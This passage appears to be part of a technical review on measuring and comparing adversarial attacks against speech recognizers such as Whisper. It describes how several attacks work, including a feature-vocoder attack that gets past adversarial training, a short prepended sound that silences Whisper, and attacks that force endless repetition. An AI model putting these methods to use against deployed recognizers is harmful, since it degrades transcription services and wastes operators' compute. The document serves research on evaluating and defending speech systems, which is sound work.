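DE wins clearly. Raising the lowest acceptable WER to 0.38 gives

OP: 0.93 × 0.03 + 0.22 × 0.03 = 0.0345

DE: 1.29 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0194

Now OP wins, although no attack has changed.

The ranking reverses because the two pairs share most of their area, and only the unshared parts affect the comparison. DE alone covers the strip between PESQs of 3.93 and 4.29, from w up to a WER of 0.39. OP alone covers a thin region above that, where it causes slightly more errors at the same PESQ. The OP region has an area of 0.0187 at both w = 0 and w = 0.38. The DE strip has an area of 0.36 × (0.39 − w), which is 0.1404 at w = 0 but only 0.0036 at w = 0.38. The two areas are equal when w is about 0.338, so DE ranks higher when w is below that and OP ranks higher when w is above it. By the same calculation, the ranking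 switches at a WER of about 37% on Sphinx and 28% on Google.

Lowering the PESQ limit from 3.0 to −0.5 would not change the winner. The highest WER in each pair is 44%, so both areas would grow by 3.5 × 0.44 = 1.54.

### Choosing the worst acceptable point

A common rule for setting the hypervolume reference point is to take the lowest value of each measure on the combined front and subtract a tenth of that measure's range. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses this rule and warns that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to the choice. On DeepSpeech, the combined front runs from 3.22 to 4.29 in PESQ and from 39% to 44% in WER, so the reference point is a PESQ of 3.11 and a WER of 38.5%. OP has the larger hypervolume, at 0.024 against 0.007.

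This rule makes the result depend on which other attacks are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds a weak but very quiet attack, with a PESQ of 4.45 and a WER of 10%. It joins the front, and the lowest acceptable WER falls from 38.5% to 6.6%. The new attack dominates neither DE nor OP, but it reverses their order, and DE now beats OP by 0.388 to 0.290.

Li and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on where to put the reference point when a user's preferences are unknown. A distant point favors sets with extreme solutions. In their example, where lower values are better, one set has two solutions at the ends of the front and another has four in the middle. With the point at (6, 6), the middle set covers an area of 19 and the extreme set covers 11. At (11, 11), the extreme set covers more, 96 to 94. If the point is exactly at the front's worst values, the solutions at the ends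 add no area. For instance, DE-Important would add none on DeepSpeech if the lowest acceptable WER were 39%.

For speech attacks, it makes more sense to choose the point before seeing the results, based on what an attacker could use. A PESQ of 3.0 fits Wu and Rajan's standard for good quality. The natural limit for WER is the recognizer's score on the unaltered clips, since an attack that causes no new errors is useless. If the researchers measured WER against the recognizer's transcript of each unaltered clip, this limit is zero and DE wins. If they used the true text, the limit is DeepSpeech's ordinary WER on these clips, and OP would win if that rate was above 33.8%. A study can also publish the values at which the winner changes, so readers can apply their own limit.

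Ishibuchi (2022) recommends using more than one measure, partly because different reference points give different rankings. The units matter less. Expressing WER as a percentage multiplies every area by 100, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but converting SNR from decibels to a power ratio could change the ranking because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

### What a larger area guarantees

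One set of attacks is better than another overall if it matches or beats every attack in the other set and the reverse isn't true. The better set always has the larger hypervolume, as long as the worst acceptable point is low enough to include the attacks that make the difference. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), only measures that build on hypervolume are known to have this property.

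A larger hypervolume proves only that the other set isn't better overall. On DeepSpeech, for example, neither the OP pair nor the DE pair is better overall, but one always has the larger hypervolume unless they tie.

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) proves that no finite list of scores, each calculated from one front alone, can always establish whether one front is better than another. The proof uses a line along which one measure improves as the other worsens. Any selection of points on this line is a possible front, and there are more such selections than finite lists of real numbers, so some different fronts must receive identical scores. The theorem allows fronts of any size, including infinite ones, but it explains why researchers also use measures that compare two fronts directly.

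### Coverage

Another way to compare fronts is coverage, C(A, B), which is the share of attacks in set B that at least one attack in set A matches or beats on both word error rate and audio similarity.

On DeepSpeech, C(OP, DE) is 50%, because OP-All covers DE-All but neither OP attack covers DE-Important. C(DE, OP) is 0%, because neither DE attack covers an OP attack. The values on Google are the same as on DeepSpeech. On Sphinx, both are 0%, because all four attacks are on the front.

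Coverage doesn't require a worst acceptable point, and it gives an exact test for whether one set is better than another. A is better than B overall if and only if C(A, B) is 100% and C(B, A) is below 100%. If neither set meets this condition against the other, coverage doesn't rank them. On DeepSpeech, OP's coverage is 50% against 0% for DE-Important, but OP isn't better overall because DE-Important has higher PESQ.

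Zitzler and colleagues point out that coverage doesn't measure how much better one set is than another. OP covers half of the DE pair on both DeepSpeech and Google, but its lead is much larger on Google. On DeepSpeech, OP-All ties with DE-All on WER and leads by 0.09 in PESQ. On Google, OP-Important leads DE-All by a point of WER and 0.80 in PESQ.

They recommend the epsilon indicator, which gives the smallest factor by which one set would have to improve to cover the other. On DeepSpeech, the OP pair would have to raise both scores by 9.2% to cover DE, because OP-Important would need to reach a PESQ of 4.29. The DE pair would have to raise both by only 5.1% to cover OP, because DE-Important would need to reach a WER of 41%. Since both pairs would have to improve, neither is better overall. Percentages suit PESQ badly because its scale starts at −0.5. Adding 0.5 to every PESQ, so that the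 scale starts at zero, would change the 9.2% to 8.1%.

### Attainment curves

The calculations so far give each attack one average point. Attainment curves also show how results vary between recordings. Fonseca and Fleming (1996) developed them in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* for randomized search algorithms, which produce a different front on each run. For each combination of scores, they calculated the share of runs in which the algorithm did at least that well.

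For attacks on speech, recordings can take the place of runs. The attainment function is then

α(p, w) = share of recordings on which the attack produced at least one version with a PESQ of at least p and a WER of at least w

The table shows an invented attack on four clips. For each clip, it gives the highest PESQ the attack achieved while causing at least the stated WER. The last two columns give the PESQ the attack reached on at least half and on at least three quarters of the clips.

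| WER of at least | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Half of clips | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.0 | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 80% | – | 3.0 | – | 3.4 | 3.0 | – |
| 100% | – | – | – | 3.4 | – | – |

The "half of clips" column is the 50% attainment curve, not an average of scores. This is an advantage because an average may be unreachable. Suppose a clip's front has one version with a PESQ of 4.4 and a WER of 10%, and another with a PESQ of 2.6 and a WER of 90%. Their average is a PESQ of 3.5 and a WER of 50%, but neither version does that well on both measures. Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001), in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, warn about such averages and show that the attainment function can serve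 as the mean of a collection of fronts.

If one attack's front matches or beats another's on every clip, its attainment function is at least as high everywhere, and none of its curves is worse than the other's. The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale of PESQ would change the axis labels but not which attack does better.

However, different clips can account for different parts of a curve. In the table, clips 1 and 4 set the 50% curve at a WER of 20%, while clips 2 and 4 set it at 40%. As Fonseca and Fleming acknowledge, the curve therefore doesn't establish that half of the clips reach both points. It also omits which clip produced each result, so it can't be used to calculate how often one attack beats another on the same clip.

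Attainment is closely related to hypervolume. With the worst acceptable point at a PESQ of 3.0 and a WER of 0, the four clips have hypervolumes of 0.28, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.355. Integrating α over all scores better than that point gives the same number. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) proves this for searches that track quality over time, and the same argument applies here. The curves show detail that the mean hides. Here, clip 4 alone accounts for half of the total hypervolume.

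Attainment surfaces can also show where on the front one method outperforms another. Fonseca and Fleming ran two versions of a genetic algorithm 21 times each on an engineering design problem. At 95% confidence, the version with extra rules to spread out its solutions did better at the ends of the front and worse in the middle. At 99%, the difference in the middle was no longer significant. They caution that testing many neighboring points makes it hard to name an overall winner. In machine learning, *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) compares language model designs and uses attainment surfaces to show how fronts vary between runs.

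### Ratio scores

A ratio score divides an attack's success by its loss of quality. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, use one for attacks on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking rather than what they say. Their transferability-perception ratio is

match rate / (8 − perception score)

The match rate is the share of altered recordings that make both the attacker's own model and the target model name the same wrong speaker. The perception score predicts listeners' similarity ratings and runs from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. The researchers describe the ratio as the success gained per unit of lost quality, which is slightly inexact because the denominator is 1 for a perfect recording, which has lost no quality.

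They used the ratio to compare sounds that an attacker could mix into speech. It was 0.29 for the sound of a brook and 0.16 for one piece of rock music. But 0.29 could mean a match rate of 29% with a perfect perception score, 58% with a score of 6, or 87% with a score of 5, and an attacker might care a great deal which it is. The ratio also ranks an attack that sounds perfect but works 15% of the time (0.15) slightly above one that always works but sounds as bad as possible (0.14).

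Their broader finding in favor of environmental sounds holds without the ratio. These sounds had higher average match rates than added noise or changes in pitch and rhythm, and listeners generally rated them higher.

A ratio respects dominance, provided that the attack has some success, because improving either score raises it. But it also fixes an exchange rate between the two measures. A similar formula for Wu and Rajan's data would be WER / (5.5 − PESQ), since PESQ goes up to 4.5. On DeepSpeech, DE-Important scores 0.32, OP-Important 0.26 and OP-All 0.19. If k is the highest ratio in the comparison, every attack satisfies

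WER ≤ k × (5.5 − PESQ)

which is the same as

WER + k × PESQ ≤ 5.5 × k

Only the winner reaches the limit, so it also has the highest weighted sum when one point of PESQ counts as much as k of WER. Here k is 0.32, or 32 points of WER. This weight follows from the constant in the formula and the best attack in the comparison, not from anyone's choice.

With a weighted sum, DE-Important scores highest if a point of PESQ is worth more than about 5.6 points of WER, OP-Important if it is worth between 4.2 and 5.6, and OP-All if it is worth less. The ratio doesn't show that the best attack depends on this weighting. Some attacks on the front don't score highest under any weighting, and these can't rank first by the ratio either.

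### A procedure for comparing attacks

A reliable comparison first requires testing each attack at several strengths. With only two points per method, the OP and DE hypervolumes depend heavily on which settings the researchers chose. Wu and Rajan call a frame important if silencing it alone changes the transcript, and they note that this threshold is adjustable. A researcher could rank the frames by the number of errors that silencing them causes, then alter the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. This would add points between Important and All. For attacks that add noise, researchers could vary the noise limit instead. Every attack should get the same number of settings and queries.

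The next step is to build a front for each clip and attack, after removing versions that cause no new errors or sound too bad to use. The clips, reference text and similarity score have to be the same for all attacks. A clip on which an attack produced nothing usable should stay in the data with a hypervolume of zero, since dropping it would reward the attack for failing on difficult speech.

Researchers can combine results across clips by averaging the hypervolumes, all measured from the same worst acceptable point, fixed in advance, and by drawing attainment curves for 25%, 50% and 75% of clips. They should also calculate the difference in hypervolume between two attacks on each clip. Published averages can't replace these calculations, because the hypervolume of an average point is generally not the average of the hypervolumes.

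The last step is to resample the 200 clips, as for the front counts, to estimate how much the result depends on the choice of clips. A program recalculates the average difference for several thousand samples and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each time it draws a clip, it must use both attacks' results for that clip, because a hard clip lowers both scores.

Suppose one attack leads by an average of 0.12, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 across 200 clips. The 95% range is roughly 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.8/√200, or 0.01 to 0.23, so the lead is probably real. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the range would include zero.

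If several clips come from the same speaker, the program should draw speakers instead of clips, because one unusual voice can affect all of that person's recordings. Attacks that use random choices also need several runs on each clip, because a lucky run could make a method look better than it is. The comparison has to be repeated for each recognizer, since even the five averages in Wu and Rajan's table give a different front on Sphinx than on DeepSpeech.

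## Setting a quality floor first: the feature-vocoder attack of 2026

Comparing attacks by noise level, front or area requires a similarity score that works for all of them. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues compared six attacks and could not use SNR, because five add sound to the original recording while the sixth, their own, generates a new waveform. They instead set a quality floor, a minimum level of predicted speech quality, and maximized the errors each attack caused while keeping its audio at or above that level.

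### Rebuilding speech from features

Their attack passes a recording x through WavLM, a neural network that describes each short frame of speech as a list of numbers, called features. It adds a change δ to these features, E(x). A vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from such a description, then turns the altered features into sound:

altered recording = V(E(x) + δ)

δ may be at most a tenth the size of E(x). A ratio of one tenth would correspond to 20 dB in the SNR formula, but this limit applies to the features and does not determine how much the waveform changes.

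The attack adjusts δ over 50 steps to make the correct transcript less likely. It also penalizes features that jump from frame to frame and excess energy above 6 kHz, since both can produce audible artifacts. Rebuilding the speech adds few errors by itself. When the researchers removed the goal of misleading the recognizer, WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings.

### Why SNR penalizes a rebuilt voice

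To calculate SNR for rebuilt speech, researchers have to treat the whole difference between the two waveforms as the perturbation. This difference can be large even when the recordings sound the same, because SNR is far more sensitive than the ear to phase, the position of each sound wave in its cycle. Suppose a vocoder reproduces a tone at the right pitch and loudness but with its phase off by an angle θ. Then

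SNR = −10 log10(2 − 2 cos θ)

A phase error of 6° gives an SNR of about 20 dB, 60° gives 0 dB and 180° gives −6 dB. Even a delay of one sample (1/16,000 of a second at a common sampling rate) reduces the SNR of a 1 kHz tone to 8 dB. Aligning the files corrects a uniform delay, but a vocoder's phase errors vary with time and frequency. If the phases are unrelated, cos θ averages zero and the SNR is −3 dB, the same as for the useless attack that replaces speech with equally loud noise.

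*Spectral Codecs* (Langman, Jukić and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with HiFi-GAN, the type of vocoder that Liao and colleagues used, and compared it with a codec that compresses and restores the waveform directly.

| Measure | Waveform codec | HiFi-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant SNR | 7.9 dB | −23.1 dB |
| Listener rating, 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| ViSQOL | 4.29 | 4.70 |

Scale-invariant SNR, like correlation, ignores volume, and −23.1 dB corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07. Yet listeners rated the two almost equally, and the untouched recordings only slightly higher, at 3.96. HiFi-GAN's output is even closer to the original by ViSQOL, which compares the spectra of the output and the original.

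Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *GOMPSNR* that, on speech from another vocoder, SNR had a correlation of no more than 0.1 with any of five perceptual quality scores. They proposed a replacement that compares how phase changes between neighboring times and frequencies, rather than the phase itself. It agreed much better with most of the five scores.

PESQ also works better on rebuilt speech. The best vocoder Dai and colleagues tested reached a PESQ of about 4.1 on ordinary speech. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues calculated PESQ for their synthesizer attack against unaltered speech from the same synthesizer, so the score excluded the synthesizer's own effect on the sound. An attacker who starts from a real person's recording can't rely on this comparison alone, because it would also hide any change the vocoder made to the voice.

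An attack can also target a recognizer's internal features without rebuilding the speech. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) look for a perturbation that disrupts the features computed by several networks. They add it to the original waveform, so they can still report SNR.

### Choosing the strongest setting above the floor

Liao and colleagues tested each attack at several strengths on a separate set of recordings. They discarded every setting that scored below 2.5 on DNSMOS, NISQA or UTMOS. From the rest, they kept

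best setting = the one with the highest WER on Whisper-small

and used it in all later tests. Whisper-small was the public stand-in on which they built the altered recordings, in the hope that these would also mislead recognizers the attacker can't inspect.

For their own attack, they also varied the weight of the sound-quality penalty and the limit on δ separately. A heavier penalty generally improved predicted quality and gradually lowered WER, while a lighter one raised WER only marginally. Removing the penalty altogether lowered both WER and predicted quality. The limit on δ had a stronger effect. Loosening it beyond a tenth could raise WER further but made predicted quality much worse on all three predictors.

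The researchers chose a penalty weight of 1 and a limit of 0.1. They describe this choice both as a good balance between errors and quality and as the result of the selection rule. These descriptions may conflict, because the rule should have selected a lighter penalty if one raised WER at all and kept quality above 2.5. Results on the separate recordings could explain the difference, and the effect on WER would be small in any case.

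### The ranking reverses under defenses

The table gives results for LibriSpeech. The last column is for a version of Whisper-small trained on altered recordings, a defense called adversarial training. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are related to PGD, and SlothSpeech is an attack meant mainly to slow the recognizer down.

| Attack | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS | WER, undefended | WER, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
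| None | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 | 61.06% | 8.69% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 77.65% | 16.20% |
| VMI-FGSM | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 78.84% | 30.29% |
| SlothSpeech | 2.90 | 3.15 | 3.46 | 39.50% | 9.38% |
| Muting Whisper | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.73 | 99.52% | 6.11% |
| Feature-vocoder | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 | 75.43% | 71.26% |

Muting Whisper, which puts a short sound before the speech, dominates every other attack on the undefended recognizer but has almost no effect on the defended one. VMI-FGSM's WER is 3.4 points higher than the feature-vocoder attack's without a defense and 41 points lower with one. Both tests use the same altered recordings, so the quality scores are also the same.

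The feature-vocoder attack kept a large lead under all four kinds of adversarial training in the study, with an average WER of 69.9% against 33.7% for VMI-FGSM. The lead varied more with defenses that process the recording before or during transcription. It was 26 points with a low-pass filter and 28 with AudioPure, which tries to regenerate clean speech. It was less than 2 points with WaveGuard, which transforms the audio, and 0.3 with a defense that varies the recognizer's numerical precision.

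Liao and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that existing defenses target noise added to the waveform. Training a recognizer on such noise doesn't prepare it for rebuilt speech. Their comparison doesn't show whether training on rebuilt speech would remove the advantage.

The undefended WER of 75.43% is effectively a white-box result, because the researchers used Whisper-small both to build the recordings and to test them. Without a defense, the same recordings gave a WER of 52.96% on Whisper-large, 42.12% on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and 39.80% on HuBERT.

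### A floor selects one point from each curve

A quality floor resembles the fixed noise levels in the error-curve studies, but it does not ensure that attacks have equal quality, because an attack can stop well above the floor. VMI-FGSM narrowly leads in WER without a defense, but its predicted quality is about a point lower than the feature-vocoder attack's on both NISQA and UTMOS. The feature-vocoder attack scores close to clean speech on both measures.

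The tested settings partly explain these gaps. For the limit on δ, the researchers tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 times the size of the features. A value such as 0.2 might have caused more errors and still met the floor. For PGD, the chosen noise limit was the highest they tried, yet all three quality scores were at least 0.26 above the floor. A higher limit might also have met the floor, so the 61.06% may understate what PGD can do under this rule.

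Moving the floor can also change the winner. Take two invented attacks, M and N, each tested at three strengths.

| Strength | Quality, M | WER, M | Quality, N | WER, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.6 | 20% | 3.5 | 55% |
| Medium | 3.1 | 45% | 3.0 | 65% |
| Strong | 2.6 | 80% | 2.3 | 90% |

With a floor of 3.0, both attacks use the medium setting and N wins, 65% to 45%. With a floor of 2.5, M can use its strong setting but N can't, so M wins, 80% to 65%. With a floor of 2.0, both can use the strong setting and N wins again, 90% to 80%.

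The published comparison is similarly sensitive to the quality floor. Raising the floor from 2.50 to 2.55 would rule out the chosen settings of both MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. If switching to another setting lowered VMI-FGSM's WER by 3.5 points, the feature-vocoder attack would have the higher WER on the undefended recognizer. The result under adversarial training is much less sensitive, because there the feature-vocoder attack has both higher quality and a far higher WER.

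Researchers who have tested several attack strengths can avoid relying on one floor by plotting the highest WER that each attack reaches at every floor. The plot is a staircase that falls as the floor rises, and the area under it is the hypervolume from the previous section. For floors from 2.0 upward, with WER as a fraction, this area is 0.81 for M and 1.00 for N. N is therefore better overall, although M reaches a higher WER at a floor of 2.5.

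### The same floor on three different scales

How strict a floor of 2.5 is depends on the predictor. Clean speech scores 3.07 on DNSMOS, so an attack can lose only 0.57 points there, but it can lose more than 1.2 on NISQA and UTMOS, where clean speech scores 3.71 and 3.76. The predictors also react differently to noise. MI-FGSM lowered DNSMOS by 0.27 points and NISQA by 1.19. A floor set relative to clean speech would account for the different starting points. If an attack could lose no more than half a point on any predictor, only the chosen settings of Muting Whisper and the feature-vocoder attack would qualify.

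Differences in training may contribute to such disagreements. According to *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching* (2025), DNSMOS was trained to rank noise suppressors and is less reliable on other kinds of damage. *Attacking UTMOS* explains that UTMOS was trained on synthetic speech. Such speech is probably closer to a vocoder's output than to a recording with added noise.

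Individual UTMOS scores can be too high or too low around the 2.5 floor. In *Attacking UTMOS*, recordings with random noise averaged 2.51, just enough to pass, but 14 listeners rated them 2.01. Recordings altered through a neural codec averaged 2.01 and would have failed, but listeners rated them 3.50. Unlike the noisy recordings, the codec recordings were designed to lower the score, so errors that large may be rare in practice.

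Requiring a passing score from all three predictors gives some protection when one of them scores too high, but it also makes the test stricter when one scores too low. The floor applies to averages, so an attack that averages 2.52 probably has many individual recordings below 2.5.

### High quality without likeness

All three predictors score a recording without comparing it to the original, so the floor can't ensure that the voice or the words stay the same. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry, T13, in a contest to clean up damaged recordings. T13 used a generative model and a vocoder to produce new speech. Among the 22 systems in its track (a count that includes the unprocessed recordings), it ranked first on DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS but last on similarity to the speaker's voice.

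T13 sometimes changed the words as well. On Chinese speech, it had a DNSMOS of 3.16, but a recognizer transcribed only 20.1% of the characters correctly, compared with 69.3% for the unprocessed recordings. The researchers found that it occasionally made up spoken content, especially when the input was very noisy.

T13's average scores of 3.10, 3.74 and 2.53 would pass Liao and colleagues' quality floor. Every other system in the track would fail on UTMOS, including the overall winner, which had the best speaker similarity. Low scores are unsurprising because the recordings were badly damaged to begin with, but the only system to pass would still have been T13, which changed the voice most.

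Such a change would be a serious flaw in an attack. If the vocoder replaces a word with a similar one, the recognizer may transcribe the new word correctly, but the transcription would count as an error against the original text and raise the attack's WER. Liao and colleagues do compare one example directly with its original recording and report a correlation of 0.97 between the two spectrograms, which show energy by time and frequency. Their listening test provides better evidence than this single example.

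### The listening test

Ten volunteers each judged two sets of 100 samples. In one set, they heard a clean clip and its altered version and reported whether they noticed any difference. They judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. In the other set, they heard only altered clips and flagged any with noticeable distortion or suspicious artifacts. They found no such problems in 92% of the clips.

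The volunteers also transcribed the altered clips, with a WER of 5.47%. This is strong evidence that the attack mostly preserved the words. Even if the attack caused all these errors, they would account for only a small part of Whisper-small's 75.43% WER. Having the volunteers transcribe the clean clips would show how many errors they make without the attack.

The 86% is harder to interpret because the researchers report no control pairs. A volunteer who always answered "no difference" without listening carefully would have counted in the attack's favor on every pair. Pairs with an obvious difference would expose such volunteers, and identical pairs would show how often people report a difference that isn't there. *Beyond Lp clipping* (2021), which tested a different attack, used identical clips in four of its ten questions.

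In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin and colleagues asked listeners whether single clips contained any background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of clips from the paper's masking attack and 66% of clips from an earlier attack. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when listeners compared the masking attack's clips directly with the originals, they preferred the originals 66% of the time. Listeners can therefore notice differences in pairs that they miss in single clips, so the 86% is more informative than the 92%.

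Liao and colleagues' volunteers heard altered clips only from the feature-vocoder attack. The test therefore supports the claim that this attack is hard to notice, but it doesn't show how much better the attack sounds than VMI-FGSM. That comparison still depends on the three predictors.

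## What word error rate misses: silenced, repeated and altered transcripts

In Liao and colleagues' comparison, Muting Whisper had the highest WER on the undefended recognizer, at 99.52%. It makes the recognizer return nothing. An empty transcript gets about the same WER as one in which every word is wrong, although the two suit different attackers. Other recent attacks make the recognizer repeat itself or change one important word, and WER is a poor measure of that damage too.

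### An empty transcript

Whisper writes a transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stops when it produces an end marker. For Muting Whisper (2024), Vyas Raina and colleagues tuned a 0.64-second sound on a set of training recordings to maximize the chance that the first token would be the end marker. An attacker can put this sound before almost any recording without altering the speech or knowing what the speaker will say.

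If the transcript is empty, every word in the reference counts as a deletion, so WER is exactly 100%. A recognizer that outputs ten wrong words for eight spoken ones has a WER of 125%, which makes the attack look stronger than one that produces an empty transcript. An attacker who wants to make a conversation unsearchable would probably prefer the empty transcript, since a garbled one can still contain a correct name. An attacker who wants to mislead a reader would prefer a fluent but wrong sentence, because an empty transcript makes the failure obvious.

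Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, retested the attack on TED talk recordings, using two small English-only versions of Whisper. Besides WER, they reported the share of empty transcripts and the average transcript length. The attack left 93.3% of transcripts empty on one version and 94.3% on the other, with WERs of 96.9% and 96.4%. A reader could not tell from WER alone that nearly all the errors were missing words.

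### Asking for less than silence

Raina and colleagues had limited the sound's amplitude to 0.02, where 1 is the loudest possible sample. Wong and Shen found that about 0.005 was enough on the small versions, which is 12 dB quieter. At that level, they could also shorten the sound from 0.64 to about 0.4 seconds.

The researchers then relaxed the goal by encouraging the end marker anywhere within the first few tokens, rather than requiring it as the first, so that some words could come through. Fewer transcripts were empty, but judged by WER, the amplitude limit could fall from about 0.0025 to 0.00125, another 6 dB. In a separate test, the length could fall from about 0.4 to 0.3 seconds. The evidence is thin, because they read these limits off graphs of mostly single runs, and training on the larger version did not converge.

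The result is in the expected direction, though, because every perturbation that silences a recognizer also meets the weaker goal of leaving at most a few words. The quietest perturbation that meets the weaker goal is therefore at least as quiet as the quietest one that silences the recognizer.

Changing the definition of success can therefore shift the whole trade-off curve. Suppose an attack on one recording can cause a single wrong word at an SNR of 45 dB, get half the words wrong at 34 dB and empty the transcript at 25 dB. Three studies using different definitions could correctly report that the attack succeeds at 45, 34 and 25 dB. The noise power at 25 dB is 100 times that at 45 dB, although the attack is the same. The noise that different attacks need can be compared at equal success only if success is defined the same way for all of them.

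### Repetition and computing cost

*MORE*, the attack by Gao and colleagues, keeps Whisper from ending its transcript. Its first stage is an ordinary white-box attack that makes the correct transcript less likely. The second makes the end marker less likely and steers Whisper toward a transcript containing its current output twice. At intervals, the attack doubles the new, longer output again. This is easier because recognizers like Whisper tend to continue a repetition once it has started. The researchers separate the stages because many tokens contribute to the goal of causing errors but only one determines when the transcript ends, so one goal often dominates the other when both are pursued together.

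The attack was tested on five sizes of Whisper. These are the results for the smallest and largest on 500 LibriSpeech recordings, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB.

| Attack | WER, tiny | Tokens, tiny | WER, large | Tokens, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.66% | 22 | 3.01% | 22 |
| PGD | 93.17% | 35 | 33.33% | 22 |
| SlothSpeech | 46.80% | 119 | 34.21% | 80 |
| MORE | 91.01% | 296 | 53.72% | 301 |

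On Whisper-tiny, PGD has a slightly higher WER than MORE at the same noise level, so it dominates MORE on the two usual measures. But MORE's transcripts are over eight times as long, so neither attack dominates the other if length counts as a third measure.

The WERs in the table also understate the repetition. Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the reference before scoring it and capped WER at 100%. In the ordinary calculation, a transcript of M words needs at least M − N insertions when the reference has N words, so

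WER ≥ (M − N) / N

With tokens standing in for words, 301 against 22 gives a WER of at least 1,268%.

Cutting a transcript short before scoring it can make a badly damaged one look nearly correct. In one example, SlothSpeech left most of a 31-word sentence intact and then added "Yeah, you're not" at least 18 times. The published WER is 16.13%, but counting the whole transcript would give more than 190%.

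A stripped-down version of MORE, with only the repetition goal left, shows the same problem on average. Its truncated WER on another set of read speech was 6.97%, barely above the 5.34% without an attack, but the average transcript grew from 19 tokens to 270. The attack fails by that measure, yet it would be one of the strongest in the study by ordinary WER, even though Whisper got most of the original words right. Reporting insertions separately distinguishes added words from misrecognized ones. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software that writes up medical conversations, does this with an insertion rate, the number of inserted words per 100 words of reference text.

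Long transcripts also take up more of the recognizer operator's computing time. Gao and colleagues estimate that MORE multiplies the computation per recording by 9.7 to 13.7, depending on the size of Whisper. Those multiples are ratios of token counts and leave out the encoder, which processes a full 30-second window for any shorter recording, attacked or not, so the increase in total computation is probably much smaller. Running time is a better measure of the harm, and for Whisper-large the researchers found that it grew almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Neither WER nor a similarity score measures the added computing time.

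### Small gains near the ceiling

Once an untargeted attack has made every word wrong or missing, WER is at least 100%, and only more insertions can raise it. More noise may then add very few errors while making the recording sound worse.

*SoundBreak*, for example, trains perturbations against a model that answers questions about videos, then tests them on Whisper Large-v2 without retraining them. Each perturbation is a ten-second sound that repeats for the length of the recording. The paper tries six training goals and a combination of all six. Three of the goals are to change the video model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input.

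The table gives the increase in WER over clean speech and two similarity scores. LPIPS is a score for comparing images, applied here to spectrograms, and lower is better. SI-SNR is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, and higher is better.

| Training goal | WER increase | LPIPS | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer unlikely | 97.2 points | 0.22 | −11.48 dB |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 95.9 points | 0.08 | −1.77 dB |
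| All six goals | 49.1 points | 0.14 | −6.23 dB |
| Reduce attention to the video | 10.0 points | 0.07 | −1.02 dB |
| Randomize attention | 6.2 points | 0.06 | 0.05 dB |
| Increase attention to the audio | 4.7 points | 0.06 | 0.33 dB |
| Change the model's hidden states | 3.6 points | 0.06 | 0.56 dB |

Of the top two attacks, the first causes more errors and the second is closer to the original on both similarity scores, so neither dominates the other. But few attackers would accept the first attack's 9.7 dB lower SI-SNR, or about nine times as much relative noise power, for only 1.3 more points of WER. If Whisper's WER on the clean recordings was around 3%, as Gao and colleagues measured for its large version, both attacks had already reached a WER of roughly 100%.

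Further down the table, the encoder attack raises word error rate by 86 points more than the attack that reduces attention to the video, though its SI-SNR is only 0.75 dB lower. It also dominates the combined attack. These comparisons suggest that a perturbation's structure matters at least as much as its size, whereas *SoundBreak* concludes that speech recognizers respond mainly to size.

At an SI-SNR of −1.77 dB, the perturbation has 1.5 times the power of the speech, and at −11.48 dB it has about 14 times. The researchers describe the encoder attack's distortion as relatively small, but its noise power relative to the speech is about 150 times what it would be at 20 dB, the level Olivier and Raj treat as acceptable. People may still make out the words, because the perturbations started from a recording of ringing bells and are more structured than random noise, but they would probably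 notice the added sound.

The similarity scores are also identical to those that *SoundBreak* gives for the video model, so they may describe the sound of the videos rather than the audiobook recordings that Whisper transcribed. The attacks would probably rank in the same order on both, but the decibel values could differ.

### When an attack counts as a success

Many studies turn WER into a success rate by setting a threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide which attack looks better. Suppose two attacks are each tested on the same ten recordings of 20 words each. Attack A causes one wrong word in every recording. Attack B causes every word to be wrong in six recordings and has no effect on the other four.

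| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings with any error | 100% | 60% |
| Share with a WER of at least 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Average WER | 5% | 60% |

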